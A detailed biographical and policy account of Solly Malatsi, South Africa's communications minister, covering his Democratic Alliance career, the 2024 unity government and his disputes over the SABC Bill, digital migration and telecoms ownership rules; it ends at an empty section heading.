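# Solly Malatsi: from Democratic Alliance politics to South Africa's communications ministry

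## Education, party work and Parliament, to June 2024

Mmoba Solomon "Solly" Malatsi (born 1985) is a South African politician of the Democratic Alliance (DA). He has been Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies since July 2024. He is the first communications minister of the democratic era from outside the African National Congress (ANC), as Sehloho (2024) noted in *Solly Malatsi appointed as South Africa's new communications minister*. His department writes South Africa's national artificial intelligence policy, and he answers for it in Cabinet and Parliament.

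### Parties, lists and shadow ministers

The ANC held a majority in Parliament from 1994 until the election of May 2024. For the ten years that Malatsi sat in Parliament before that election, the DA was the official opposition, the largest party outside government. In the 2014 and 2019 elections, South Africans voted for a party rather than a named candidate. Each party won a share of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, the lower house, in proportion to its vote. It filled those seats from the top of its candidate lists, one national and one for each province, which it had ranked before the election. An MP's prospects therefore depended heavily on what the party thought of him.

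Opposition parties appoint shadow ministers to mirror the Cabinet. The DA's leader in Parliament assigns one to each minister. A shadow minister is an MP who scrutinises a single portfolio, usually as a member of the portfolio committee, which oversees the department for the National Assembly, and has no executive power. When Mmusi Maimane, who led the party until 2019, presented his team in June that year, he listed the tools of the job as motions, oral and written questions, committee work, alternative budgets and the party's own bills (Maimane, 2019).

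Malatsi was a whip for five years but never chief whip. Whips organise a party's MPs and help the chief whip make sure that they do their duties and "toe the party line", as DispatchLIVE put it in *DA names parliamentary leaders as it aims to tackle ANC head-on* (2019). The DA's MPs elect the ordinary whips from among themselves. The chief whip is chosen separately, under a system that the party's federal council approves, according to BusinessLIVE's *DA picks its caucus leadership team* (2019).

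### From Limpopo to the Cape Town mayor's office

Malatsi comes from the village of Moduane in Ga-Dikgale, in the northern province of Limpopo. He finished school at Phiri Kolobe High School in the same area, where, he told The Citizen (2014), he first took an interest in politics. He then earned a Bachelor of Administration at the University of Limpopo, majoring in public administration and development studies, and an Honours degree in political studies at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Both degrees appear in his biography on People's Assembly, a website that tracks South African MPs, and in his South African Government profile, *Mmoba Solomon "Solly" Malatsi, Mr*.

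In 2007 he joined the first class of the DA's Young Leaders Programme, which gave about twenty young people at a time a year of political training. The alumni the party named in *The DA is growing future leaders* (2022) did reach senior posts, though the party has an obvious interest in praising its own scheme. They included Geordin Hill-Lewis, by then mayor of Cape Town, and Siviwe Gwarube and Cilliers Brink, who both reappear in Malatsi's career. The Mail & Guardian reported that Helen Zille, then party leader, was pleasantly surprised to find 33 of the programme's graduates on the candidate list before the 2014 election. Zille boasted that other parties made people wait twenty years for such a chance, which Malatsi got seven years after joining the programme.

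In 2008 Malatsi became a researcher for the DA's team in Parliament, a job that largely involves finding the facts and figures MPs use in questions and speeches. He was spokesperson for Robin Carlisle, the Western Cape's provincial minister of transport and public works, from June 2009 to May 2011, and for Patricia de Lille, the mayor of Cape Town, from June 2011 to March 2014. The DA ran both governments. Malatsi therefore spent his first five years of press work explaining and defending the decisions of people in office, which is closer to a minister's position than anything he did in the following decade.

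### Sport, then housing

The DA ranked him second on its national list and first on its Limpopo list in 2014, which made his election almost certain. He took his seat on 21 May 2014, aged 28. The party also assigned him an area around the town of Giyani in northern Limpopo, since MPs elected from lists have no district of their own.

Maimane, then the DA's leader in Parliament, announced a shadow cabinet on 5 June 2014 after interviewing each MP, as BusinessTech reported in *DA announces new shadow ministry* (2014). Within a week, The Citizen reported that Malatsi had the sport and recreation portfolio. Committee records on People's Assembly show that he sat on the sport committee from 20 June 2014 to 8 December 2016 and moved that day to the committee on human settlements, the government's term for housing. The move fits a reshuffle that took effect on 1 January 2017, which Maimane (2016)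 announced in *DA announces changes to Shadow Cabinet and Parliamentary Caucus Leadership*. The committee records rule out the claim in some summaries of his career that he shadowed the housing ministry from June 2014.

As shadow sports minister, Malatsi both praised and criticised the minister, Fikile Mbalula. He began his speech on the 2015 sport budget, *Minister's Spin And Hype Belies Mediocre Accomplishments*, by congratulating Mbalula on new professional leagues for netball and basketball and on a bursary that sent talented poor children to strong sporting schools.

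Malatsi had a fuller programme on housing. In his budget speech *Every title deed delayed, is dignity denied* (2017), he granted that the ANC had housed more than four million people but argued that corrupt tendering and manipulated waiting lists had stalled progress. He wanted the state to hand over title deeds together with the keys, and he cited DA-run governments as a model because they let the public attend the meetings where contracts are awarded. He said the department, with a budget of R33 billion, lacked political will rather than money. His position had shifted slightly a year later, when he accepted in *DA offers solutions to speed up housing delivery* (2018) that grants for upgrading informal settlements would fall short as more people moved to the cities, though he still criticised how departments spent the money they had.

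Malatsi also made his most specific proposals as an MP in the 2018 speech. He called for a single national housing list, so that officials could not quietly reorder the queue. A DA government would give qualifying residents vouchers of R150,000 to build on a serviced plot or put towards an existing house. Buyers under 35 would pay no transfer fees on a first property worth less than R2 million, and people who had received a state-built house could sell it after two years instead of eight. Most of these proposals would shift decisions from the housing department to households. Malatsi gave no costs for them in the speech.

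### National spokesperson, whip and counsellor

On 15 June 2018 the DA made Malatsi a national spokesperson. The party's two spokespersons handle issues that cut across or fall outside the shadow ministers' portfolios, speak on internal party matters and are the first point of contact for journalists, as Maimane (2015) explained in *Refiloe Ntsekhe appointed DA national spokesperson*. The post also made him a member of the Federal Executive, the committee that had appointed him, and he kept the housing portfolio.

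Accounts differ on whether Malatsi succeeded Phumzile van Damme as DA national spokesperson or was an additional spokesperson alongside Refiloe Nt'sekhe, but both descriptions are valid. Van Damme resigned in February 2018, as Selfe (2018) announced in *DA thanks Phumzile van Damme for her incredible work as National Spokesperson*, and Nt'sekhe carried on alone until Malatsi filled the vacancy four months later. *Solly Malatsi appointed as DA National Spokesperson* (2018), a notice issued under his own name, described him as an "additional" spokesperson who would work alongside Nt'sekhe to strengthen the media operation before the 2019 election. A local interview in The Citizen, *DA spokesperson hails from Limpopo*, described him as taking van Damme's old position.

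He won a second term in May 2019, this time from second place on the Limpopo list and 38th on the national one. On 30 May the DA's MPs elected him one of twelve whips (Democratic Alliance, 2019). He was not among the thirteen whips they chose in November 2016, so he served as a whip only in his second term, from June 2019 to May 2024. John Steenhuisen was chief whip when that term began, followed by Natasha Mazzone in October 2019 and Gwarube in August 2022.

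In June 2019 Maimane also made him shadow minister in the Presidency, opposite the minister who helps the president with planning and with monitoring the rest of government. When Maimane stepped down as leader that October, Steenhuisen took over in Parliament and chose Malatsi as his parliamentary counsellor, an MP who assists the leader with parliamentary business. In *New DA Parliamentary leadership team ready to fight for all South Africans*, Steenhuisen (2019) presented the counsellor, the chief whip and the deputy chief whip as one team. For about a year, Malatsi was whip, counsellor, shadow minister and national spokesperson at the same time.

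Two of those jobs ended soon after the party congress of November 2020, which confirmed Steenhuisen as DA leader. On 24 November Steenhuisen (2020), in *DA appoints Siviwe Gwarube as its new National Spokesperson*, thanked Malatsi and Nt'sekhe and named Gwarube sole spokesperson. Malatsi described the change as routine, telling reporters that a spokesperson's term runs with that of the congress, according to SowetanLIVE's *Solly Malatsi steps down as DA spokesperson* (2020). In December Baxolile Nodada succeeded Malatsi as counsellor, but Malatsi kept the planning and monitoring brief, according to Polity's *Steenhuisen's first shadow cabinet reshuffle* (2020).

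According to the People's Assembly, Malatsi attended 95 of 97 committee meetings from 2014 to 2018 and 41 of 61 from 2020 to 2022. His attendance fell partly because he was only an alternate member of his committee for much of the later period. The People's Assembly also cautions that its data may be incomplete.

### Six months on communications

Malatsi sat on the communications committee from 22 February to 22 August 2022, shadowing the ministry he now heads. He opened his main speech on the subject by blaming the department's poor performance on constant cabinet reshuffles, though the DA had also often changed who held the portfolio. Van Damme, Zakhele Mbhele, Malatsi, Dianne Kohler Barnard and Mazzone all held it between June 2019 and April 2023.

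Malatsi gave the speech, *Journalistic independence of the public broadcaster must be protected at all times* (2022), in the budget debate of 18 May 2022, which the minister, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, opened with *Communications And Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2022/23*. He said the public broadcaster, the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), should resist pressure from ministers to become "a glorified communications agency for the government" and should cover all parties fairly between elections as well as during them. He gave its board and managers some credit for running the corporation better, but called their dismissal of the head of news, Phathiswa Magopeni, a lasting stain on their record. He was speaking for an opposition party that stood to gain from more even coverage, though the same principle would also apply to a DA minister.

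He spent longer on the ministry's own expenses. He said that between May 2019 and March 2022 the minister's accommodation had cost R3.6 million and the deputy minister's just over R1 million, much of it during the pandemic, when most people worked from home. The figures are hard to dispute because they came from a written reply to a parliamentary question, but he did not divide the total between the two ministers who served in that period, Ntshavheni and her predecessor, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams.

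Most of his other statements concerned the state-owned Post Office. In February 2022 he used another parliamentary reply to show that it owed suppliers R485 million on 196 unpaid invoices and had no funds to pay them (*SA Post Office too broke to pay suppliers*, 2022). In May he told the Assembly that 248 branches had closed since January 2018, and he demanded that the remaining ones resume paying the R350 monthly relief grant that many poor South Africans had collected there. By June he was arguing, in *Post Office financial losses underscore the need for review of government ownership* (2022), that only private investment could save the company, which had lost R2.3 billion in the 2020/21 financial year. He did not say how large a stake the state should give up, or why an investor would want one in a business whose revenue had just dropped by R1.2 billion.

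Malatsi wanted more public money for community newspapers and radio stations. In *Community media outlets are the lifeblood of journalism and must be supported* (2022), he said that the Media Development and Diversity Agency, a state body that supports small media, had funded 9 of the 170 community newspapers that applied to it in 2020/21. Government placed as little as 5% of its advertising with such outlets, he said, and had not delivered the 30% it had promised two years earlier. He urged it to spend more, and warned that outlets scrambling for survival are open to influences that threaten their independence. He did not address the difficulty that a government placing 30% of its advertising with small outlets also gains influence over them, though he did want the agency to help them earn more of their own income.

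### Back to the spokesperson's post

His second spell as national spokesperson began on 18 August 2022, when Steenhuisen paired him with Brink, made Gwarube chief whip and gave the communications portfolio to Kohler Barnard (Steenhuisen, 2022, *DA announces changes to National Whippery and Shadow Cabinet*). The Democratic Alliance's profile page, *Solly Malatsi*, gives June 2022 instead. August is the better date because the announcement took effect immediately and Malatsi left the communications committee four days later.

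In April 2023 the DA's federal congress elected him one of three deputy federal chairpersons, who support and stand in for the federal chairperson. He had earlier been the party's deputy chairperson in Limpopo. A leader and a committee had picked him for most of his previous national roles, but delegates from across the party voted on this one. That month the Democratic Alliance (2023) also kept him as spokesperson and appointed Werner Horn to replace Brink, who had become mayor of Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria.

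Malatsi was one of the DA's two national spokespersons going into the May 2024 election, and he took his seat in the new Assembly on 14 June. A month later, Steenhuisen (2024) named successors to Malatsi and Horn in *DA appoints Karabo Khakhau and Willie Aucamp as National Spokespersons*, because Malatsi had joined the Cabinet.

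## The 2024 appointment and the powers of the ministry

### From the election to the Cabinet

Malatsi became a minister after the election of 29 May 2024, in which his party, the DA, came second. The ANC won 159 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, 71 fewer than in 2019 and 42 short of a majority, so it needed partners to govern. The DA won 87 seats. uMkhonto weSizwe, the new party of former president Jacob Zuma, won 58, and the Economic Freedom Fighters won 39.

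Talks between the parties took two weeks and ended only after the new Assembly's first sitting had begun on 14 June, according to the DA's *The DA becomes a party of national government* (2024). Fikile Mbalula, whom Malatsi had shadowed when Mbalula was sports minister, signed a statement of intent as the ANC's secretary-general, and Helen Zille signed for the DA. The two parties agreed that the president and the Speaker would come from the ANC and the deputy Speaker from the DA (Engineering News, *GNU releases Statement of Intent, highlighting ANC, DA office bearers*). The Assembly then re-elected the ANC's leader, Cyril Ramaphosa, as president. The ANC announced that ten of the Assembly's eighteen parties had signed the statement. Together they held 287 seats and formed what they called the Government of National Unity (GNU).

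Under the ANC's *Statement of intent of the 2024 Government of National Unity*, the president chooses the ministers but should consult the leader of each minister's party. The partners decide by consensus or, failing that, by "sufficient consensus", which means the support of parties with 60% of the Assembly's seats, or 240. Without the DA, the other nine signatories had only 200, so on that wording they could not outvote it. The statement is a political agreement rather than a law, so the DA's protection depends on the ANC's willingness to honour it. Ramaphosa consulted the DA's leaders before a reshuffle in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *President Ramaphosa Makes Changes to National Executive* (2026). He gave agriculture to Willie Aucamp, one of Malatsi's successors as party spokesperson, and made no change at communications.

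Ramaphosa announced his Cabinet on Sunday 30 June 2024, and the new ministers took their oaths on 3 July. Malatsi was 38. The DA received six ministries, including agriculture for John Steenhuisen and basic education for Siviwe Gwarube. IT-Online's list of the new Cabinet also included several people from Malatsi's earlier career. Patricia de Lille, for whom he had worked in the Cape Town mayor's office, stayed on as minister of tourism. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni and Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, the two former communications ministers whose accommodation bills he had criticised in 2022, held other portfolios.

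His immediate predecessor, Mondli Gungubele of the ANC, who had been minister since March 2023, became Malatsi's deputy. In his first speech as minister, Malatsi thanked Gungubele more than once and called their relationship "a synergy that shows the potential that the GNU has", TechCentral reported.

### Priorities on taking office

Malatsi gave that speech, *Communication and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2024/25*, in Parliament on 15 July 2024, during the debate on his department's budget. He put stability first. Since 1994, the department had had 16 ministers, including Malatsi, and 14 directors-general, the officials who run it. About 18% of its posts were vacant, twice the government's target. He also promised plain language, meaningful deadlines, cooperation with outsiders and policy that would not "change arbitrarily".

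Malatsi had fewer new programmes to announce, partly because the government of national unity had not yet agreed on its own. He said he would continue the rollout of public Wi-Fi, consult broadcasters before the deadline for ending analogue television, and look for private investment in the Post Office, but he did not mention artificial intelligence.

Much of this suited the industry. Two weeks earlier, TechCentral had asked telecoms and technology companies what the new minister should do first. Vodacom, one of the largest mobile operators, wanted policy based on evidence and tested for its economic effects. Malatsi told Parliament that the department must become "obsessive about developing evidence-based policies". This promise became awkward for him in April 2026, when he had to withdraw a draft AI policy that cited nonexistent sources.

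By December 2026 Malatsi had been in the job longer than either Gungubele or Ntshavheni, though this stability was as much Ramaphosa's doing as his own.

### The department and its state bodies

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) combines two earlier departments. In 2014 Zuma split communications into one ministry for communications and another for telecommunications and postal services. Ramaphosa put both under one minister in November 2018 and announced the merger of the departments in June 2019. The combined department dates from 2020, according to *Comms department gets full complement of DDGs* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

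Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, was already there when Malatsi arrived, and Gungubele (2025), in *Deputy Minister Mondli Gungubele*, still greeted her in that post a year later. Six deputy directors-general each head a branch. In June 2026 the department filled all six posts permanently for the first time since the merger, as Mzekandaba reported:

- Tinyiko Ngobeni: digital communication, access and services
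- Mlindi Mashologu: digital society and economy
- Omega Shelembe: transformation of the sector, global partnerships and the governance of state companies
- Dick Sono: digital infrastructure and technologies
- Jeanette Morwane: media and content
- Gcobisa Soci: administration

The department is small. It planned to grow from 307 staff in 2025/26 to 338 in 2028/29. Its budget has shrunk from R3.969 billion in Malatsi's first year to R2.549 billion in 2026/27. He told Parliament in *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27* that R1.749 billion of the 2026/27 budget would go directly to state bodies, which leaves about R800 million for the department's own work. In the same speech, he presented this as a strength, describing the department as an "ecosystem enabler" that should write policy and coordinate others rather than build towers or lay fibre.

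The portfolio includes eleven state bodies, according to *Malatsi details persistent headaches at portfolio depts* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The best known is the SABC, the public broadcaster. Sentech transmits the signals of the SABC and other broadcasters. The Post Office delivers mail, and Postbank, its former division, provides basic banking. The State IT Agency (SITA) buys and runs technology for government departments. Broadband Infraco sells long-distance fibre capacity to other operators. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA) licenses and regulates telecoms and broadcasting.

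The other four are smaller. The Film and Publication Board classifies films, games and some online material, NEMISA teaches digital skills, the Universal Service and Access Agency promotes access in neglected areas, and the .ZA Domain Name Authority manages South African web addresses. Malatsi is accountable for all eleven but does not manage them day to day. Several were short of money or in governance disputes when he took over.

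### What the minister can do, and where his powers stop

A minister's first power is to have policy written. In telecoms and broadcasting, section 3 of the Electronic Communications Act lets the minister make national policy on subjects such as universal service, spectrum fees and the use of new technologies in communications. Acts Online's text of the *Electronic Communications Act, 2005* contains no general power over AI. A policy on AI in hospitals, schools or policing therefore goes well beyond the sector the Act covers, and its authority has to come mainly from the Cabinet.

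Under the Constitution, the president and the ministers develop national policy together. A minister with a major draft normally takes it to Cabinet twice, first for permission to publish it for comment, then for approval of the final text. The DA holds a minority of Cabinet seats, so Malatsi needs ANC colleagues to agree, or at least not to object.

The next step is publication in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. For policies under the Act, the minister must also consult ICASA, give the public at least 30 days to send written comments, and then publish the final version. He does not have to follow the comments, and he can shorten the 30 days if that is reasonable in the circumstances.

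Legislation takes longer because a minister needs Cabinet approval to introduce a bill, and then both houses of Parliament must pass it and the president must sign it. Malatsi's party has 87 votes in the Assembly, so it needs support from other parties to pass a bill. In May 2026 he said he would advance a bill to modernise the licensing system and seek further amendments to let foreign telecoms companies invest in approved programmes instead of selling shares to historically disadvantaged South Africans.

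Even the minister's powers depend on Parliament. When the government wanted to issue another kind of instruction to steer investment in telecoms infrastructure, it first needed Parliament to pass the *Electronic Communications Amendment Act, 2007*.

The minister can instruct ICASA through a formal notice called a policy direction. It is his quickest tool and the one that depends least on the ANC. The Act requires Cabinet approval only for directions on strategic infrastructure investment or on licensing a public entity. For other directions, the minister consults ICASA, publishes a draft, takes comments and issues the final text in his own name. He can use a direction to ask for an inquiry, set priorities for new networks or put an urgent matter before the regulator.

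ICASA, however, "must consider" a direction but does not have to follow it. Malatsi's most contested direction, which concerned ownership rules and affected satellite internet companies, shows the limits of this power. He published the draft on 23 May 2025 and the final version on 12 December. The operative clause in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Policy Direction to the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa* (2025) required ICASA to "urgently consider alignment" of its rules with the government's empowerment code for the sector. ICASA still had to decide whether to change the rules, and to write any new ones itself. The same applies to the rules on faster broadband rollout that, in the words of MyBroadband's *Communications minister Solly Malatsi wants new rules for faster fibre rollouts*, Malatsi "instructed" ICASA to develop in October 2026.

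The Act also prohibits ministers from issuing policies or directions on granting, amending, renewing or revoking licences, except where the Act allows it. The rule is meant to stop politicians from rewarding or punishing particular companies. In May 2026, Malatsi promised a direction on renewing individual network and service licences. The rule could complicate that plan, because the direction will need a basis elsewhere in the Act.

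### Who is responsible for AI

Malatsi's department leads on national AI policy. Jordan-Dyani, as director-general, is administratively responsible for it, and of the six branches, Mashologu's digital society and economy branch fits the subject most closely. But the department does not control most of what the government does with AI.

The Department of Science, Technology and Innovation, which Ramaphosa gave to Blade Nzimande in 2024, is responsible for research. It funds public science, including the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a network of university groups. A national AI policy can set goals for research, but Nzimande's department has the budget and the relationships with the scientists.

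Data protection is the responsibility of the Information Regulator, an independent body that answers to the National Assembly and enforces the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013. The Act is already binding law on AI in South Africa, though it does not use the term. With some exceptions, it forbids organisations from making decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as refusing credit, solely by automated profiling. When commenters on the ownership direction raised worries about control over data, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies referred them to the regulator and the Act.

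Many government departments buy their technology through the State Information Technology Agency (SITA), so it can affect which AI systems officials use. SITA does not make policy. Malatsi oversees it indirectly, through a board, and each department still decides what it needs.

The Presidency is the latest body to claim a role in AI policy. After a visit to Silicon Valley in November 2026, Ramaphosa gave the government 90 days to produce an AI action plan and announced a small team, led by the Presidency, with "the authority to coordinate action across government". Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, noted that it was unclear how the plan would fit with the AI policy that Malatsi's department was still rewriting. Cabinet did not settle the matter that week. According to the South African Government's *Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday,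 25 November 2026*, the plan must clarify "the requisite institutional responsibilities". Malatsi's department could therefore keep the policy but lose much of its say over how it is carried out. Ramaphosa intends to outline the programme in his State of the Nation Address in February 2027.

### A policy is not a law

A national policy records what the government intends to do. Departments can plan and budget around it, and citizens can hold ministers to it politically. But even a finished AI policy would not bind companies or the public, so nobody could be fined for ignoring it.

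The government would have two main ways to create legally enforceable duties. It could draft an AI bill, which would need approval from Cabinet and both houses of Parliament, then the president's signature. Or a minister or regulator could use existing powers to make regulations, within the limits of the law that grants them. The Information Regulator could act on personal data, for example, and ICASA on licensed networks, but neither could write general rules for AI. The department was aiming to finalise its policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends in March 2027, and any AI statute would come later.

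### The portfolio committee

Parliament oversees Malatsi mainly through the Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies, which succeeded the committee he sat on for six months in 2022. Khusela Sangoni Diko, an ANC MP and former spokesperson for Ramaphosa, chairs the current committee. It dates from July 2024, and its first task was to adopt Malatsi's first budget, as Diko (2025) recalled in *Budget Vote 4*.

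The committee can summon the minister and his officials, question them in public, hold hearings and amend his bills. It also helps fill some of the boards in the portfolio. For the SABC, the Assembly recommends the members and the president appoints them. Malatsi acknowledged the committee's role in July 2024, when he asked it to help avoid delays because several boards' terms were about to end. The committee cannot veto a policy direction or dismiss the minister, as only the president can dismiss him.

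As an opposition MP, Malatsi questioned ANC ministers in committees where the ANC had the majority and usually protected them. Diko, who now leads the scrutiny of his work, belongs to the ANC, which is the DA's main partner in government but also its main rival at elections, so she has less reason to protect him.

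## Decisions on broadcasting, satellite internet and state companies, 2024 to 2026

Malatsi's first major decision as minister was to withdraw a bill on the public broadcaster, the SABC, in November 2024. He acted without asking Cabinet, and the deputy president reversed the withdrawal within a month. His plan to end analogue television has stalled after a court challenge, and his plan to change the ownership rules for telecoms companies has stalled at the regulator.

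### The SABC Bill

The bill would have set new rules for running the SABC. The government started work on it in 2018, and Mondli Gungubele, then the minister and now Malatsi's deputy, introduced it in October 2023. Parliament had received about twenty written submissions and held oral hearings when Malatsi told the Speaker, Thoko Didiza, that he was withdrawing it.

Malatsi withdrew the SABC Bill mainly over funding, according to the South African Government's *Minister Solly Malatsi withdraws SABC Bill to prioritise a funding model*. The bill gave the minister three years to work out how to fund the SABC. Malatsi considered that too slow for a broadcaster already making losses, and he thought the bill might prolong the television licence. Only 14% of licence holders paid the annual R265 fee in 2023/24 and 15% the year after, according to MyBroadband's *Bad news about SABC TV licences* (2026).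 The SABC billed R4.9 billion in licence fees in 2024/25 but counted only R758 million of that as income.

He also objected that the bill would give the minister more influence over board appointments, a power he would have held himself. The bill would have added a commercial subsidiary with its own board, and Malatsi told the portfolio committee that Parliament had no clear role in choosing that board, according to Daily News' *Parliament stands down discussion on withdrawn SABC Bill’s comment* (2024).

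Khusela Sangoni Diko, the ANC MP who chairs the committee, said the withdrawal would "sound the death knell" for the SABC. In a statement from the Parliament of South Africa (2024), she acknowledged the concerns about funding and independence but argued that the committee could address them because the Assembly's rules let committees amend or even redraft a bill. She also warned that the SABC's collapse would be a disaster for Sentech, the state signal distributor, and would also harm more than 130 community radio stations. Civil society groups supported Malatsi, the Mail & Guardian reported, while the ANC in Parliament threatened to introduce its own bill if he did not present a new version by the end of the financial year.

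The argument soon turned to whether Malatsi could withdraw the bill. He relied on an Assembly rule that permits withdrawal before a bill's second reading. Diko at first agreed that he had this right but thought it unwise to use it. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency and a former communications minister, said the bill belonged to Cabinet and that he needed its permission to withdraw it. Malatsi confirmed to the committee that he had not taken the withdrawal to Cabinet, and said he could still do so retrospectively.

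In early December Ntshavheni announced that Deputy President Paul Mashatile had told the Speaker in writing that the bill was still before Parliament. Cabinet accepted that Malatsi had acted without malice, and she attributed the episode to protocols that "new ministers are still learning", according to the Mail & Guardian's *SABC Bill back before parliament, no sanction for Malatsi* (2024). The ruling settled who could withdraw the bill without deciding whether his criticisms of it were right.

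Later that month Malatsi challenged the Speaker over the withdrawal, and Diko called the challenge unconstitutional in another statement from Parliament of South Africa (2024). In February 2025 Diko postponed the department's briefing on the public submissions at Malatsi's request, so that he, Mashatile and Didiza could look for a solution, according to Parliament of South Africa (2025). By August they had not found one. Diko complained that the committee had received only a verbal briefing since February and threatened to start processing the bill in September unless the department showed real progress, according to a further statement from Parliament of South Africa (2025).

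The department instead began preparing a revised version, and in September 2025 it hired BMI TechKnowledge, a research firm, to design the funding model. Malatsi told Parliament that the revised bill would arrive in the 2026/27 financial year (Maqhina, 2026, *Upcoming SABC Bill*). By April 2026 the department planned only to publish it for comment that financial year and to finish it for Parliament in 2027/28. On that timetable, the new bill will be ready about two and a half to three and a half years after Malatsi tried to withdraw the old one. That is similar to the three-year delay on funding that he had criticised the old bill for allowing, and it supports Diko's warning about lost time.

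The public has seen little of the funding model. In February 2026 Malatsi asked to brief the committee behind closed doors, saying that publicity could disrupt unfinished work (Ndenze, 2026, *New funding model for SABC not ready yet*). But the firm's managing director publicly described the range of options, which included household fees, a levy on individuals and government grants, with municipalities, the tax service or banks as possible collectors. He also recommended loosening the rules on some content quotas to help the SABC control its costs.

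By August 2026 the model was with the National Treasury. Malatsi would not disclose its details to Mzekandaba, but he ruled out a compulsory household levy as "not viable in a South African context". A levy would be unpopular, and many households might refuse to pay it, as they do the licence fee. Without one, the SABC may need more money from the Treasury. The Treasury refused an SABC request for R4.7 billion, which Malatsi's department had supported and which included R1.72 billion for urgent capital spending and coverage of local elections. The SABC instead received R727 million in grants for the three years from 2026/27.

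The SABC lost R253 million in 2024/25, 28% more than the year before, and has fallen behind on payments to Sentech. In November 2026, a long power outage left it struggling to keep its television, radio and digital services on air and prompted new calls for funding reform, according to Patel (2026) in *SABC power crisis exposes deep financial woes, sparks calls for funding shake-up*.

### The end of analogue television

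South Africa has been trying for years to replace analogue television signals with digital ones, which use less of the radio spectrum and so free frequencies for mobile internet. Households with older televisions need a set-top box to decode the digital signal. The state subsidises boxes for poorer households but has been slow to distribute them. If it switches off the analogue signal before these households receive their boxes, they lose free television.

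Malatsi inherited this problem and postponed the switch-off to 31 March 2025, with the committee's approval, according to Moxii Africa's *15 years late and 12 ministers later* (2026). eMedia, which owns the free-to-air channel e.tv, went to court to stop the switch-off, as did the media campaign groups Media Monitoring Africa and the SOS Coalition. They argued that poorer households would lose access to important information because the subsidised boxes were late. eMedia also had a commercial reason to object, since losing viewers would mean losing advertising. The suspension came only a few days before the deadline.

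The two sides disagreed most about how many people would lose television. According to *Still no end in sight to South Africa's digital migration saga* (McLeod, 2026), lawyers for Media Monitoring Africa and the SOS Coalition accused Malatsi in the high court of underestimating the number, and the dispute was still unresolved in August 2026. The state would have to deliver the set-top boxes before the switch-off if the number were high, but a low number would support a quick switch-off with help for the few households left behind.

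The analogue switch-off had still not happened in October 2026, when the portfolio committee heard from twelve organisations, including the department, ICASA, the Post Office and the groups that had sued. The committee was concerned about the delays, according to Moxii Africa's *Communications Committee Concerned Over Prolonged Delays in Completing Broadcasting Digital Migration Project*. Media Monitoring Africa, one of the litigants, now operates as Moxii Africa. Malatsi had promised "meaningful deadlines" in his first speech as minister, but his own deadline for analogue television failed because set-top boxes had not reached enough homes, a problem that had also troubled the project before he took office.

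### Who may own a telecoms company

Companies that want a major telecoms licence in South Africa must be at least 30% owned by historically disadvantaged South Africans, mainly people whom apartheid excluded from owning businesses. The rule particularly hinders multinationals that prefer to own their local subsidiaries outright. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has lobbied to change the rule.

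Malatsi wants ICASA, the telecoms regulator, to accept equity equivalent programmes as an alternative. In these programmes, a multinational keeps all its shares and funds approved projects, such as training or support for small local suppliers. The government's empowerment code for the technology sector already allows this, but ICASA's licensing rules do not. The chair of the ICT sector's empowerment council, which monitors how companies apply the code, was removed in August 2026.

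His policy direction, issued in draft on 23 May 2025 and in final form on 12 December, asked ICASA to consider following the code. At a space conference in August 2026, Malatsi argued that inconsistent standards discourage investment and that the law should treat all entrants equally (Mawson, 2026, *Malatsi backs LEO operators as ICASA calls the shots*). He also said that satellite internet could reach eight to twelve million people in sub-Saharan Africa if growth is high, but fewer than 1.5 million if it is low. He attributed the difference largely to how open regulators are and what the equipment costs.

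Critics saw the direction as a favour to Starlink, which Malatsi denies. A more general argument for keeping the 30% rule is that shareholders receive a lasting part of a company's profits and some say in how it is run, while a training programme can end when its budget does. The rule also does not keep out every foreign satellite company. Amazon, which is building a satellite network to rival Starlink's, has found a way into South Africa through a partnership with Herotel, a local internet provider. Malatsi welcomed the partnership but said the government should not prescribe "a single pathway" for all operators.

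ICASA has not adopted his proposal. In May 2026 it said accepting equity equivalents would require a change in the law, which only Parliament can make. In June it published a notice listing three approvals that satellite operators generally need (Moyo, 2026, *ICASA notice sheds light on Starlink’s path into SA*). ICASA also said it could not issue new network licences for the time being and suggested that operators buy existing ones (McLeod, 2026, *Icasa's blunt message to Starlink and other satellite operators*). So even if ICASA relaxed the ownership rule now, Starlink would probably still have to buy a network licence from another company. ICASA is considering an inquiry into whether satellite companies that sell only to other operators need new network licences.

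In August, SpaceX used hearings on satellite spectrum fees to press ICASA directly for a change to the ownership rules, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *SpaceX breaks cover at Icasa satellite spectrum hearings*.

Parliament has not removed the obstacle either. Malatsi tabled a bill to amend the main telecoms law on 20 April 2026, and in August Parliament extended the deadline for public comment (Patel, 2026, *Parliament extends deadline for public input on Electronic Communications Bill*). But in October, *Starlink still no closer to SA market access* (Schutters, 2026) explained that neither the bill nor the current changes to telecoms regulations would make it easier for Starlink to enter South Africa.

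Malatsi has won some support from the industry. In November Telkom, one of the country's largest operators, said that ICASA's empowerment rules go further than the general empowerment law and may have deterred investment. McLeod (2026) reports in *Telkom wants Icasa's BEE rules eased for everyone, Starlink included* that the company wanted the rules eased for all operators, and the same terms applied to Starlink and other newcomers. Telkom would itself benefit from lighter rules, but its position is close to Malatsi's argument for equal treatment.

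Sakeliga, a business lobby group, has asked the high court to set aside ICASA's decision on Malatsi's policy and to let the regulator accept equity equivalents (McLeod, 2026, *Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa*). ICASA will oppose the application, TechCentral reported on 19 November in *Icasa to fight Sakeliga's court bid over 30% ownership rule* (2026). If Sakeliga wins, Malatsi could get the change he wants without a new law.

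His October 2026 instruction on faster broadband rollout also leaves ICASA to write the rules, though the subject is less divisive than ownership.

### The Resolve Communications dispute

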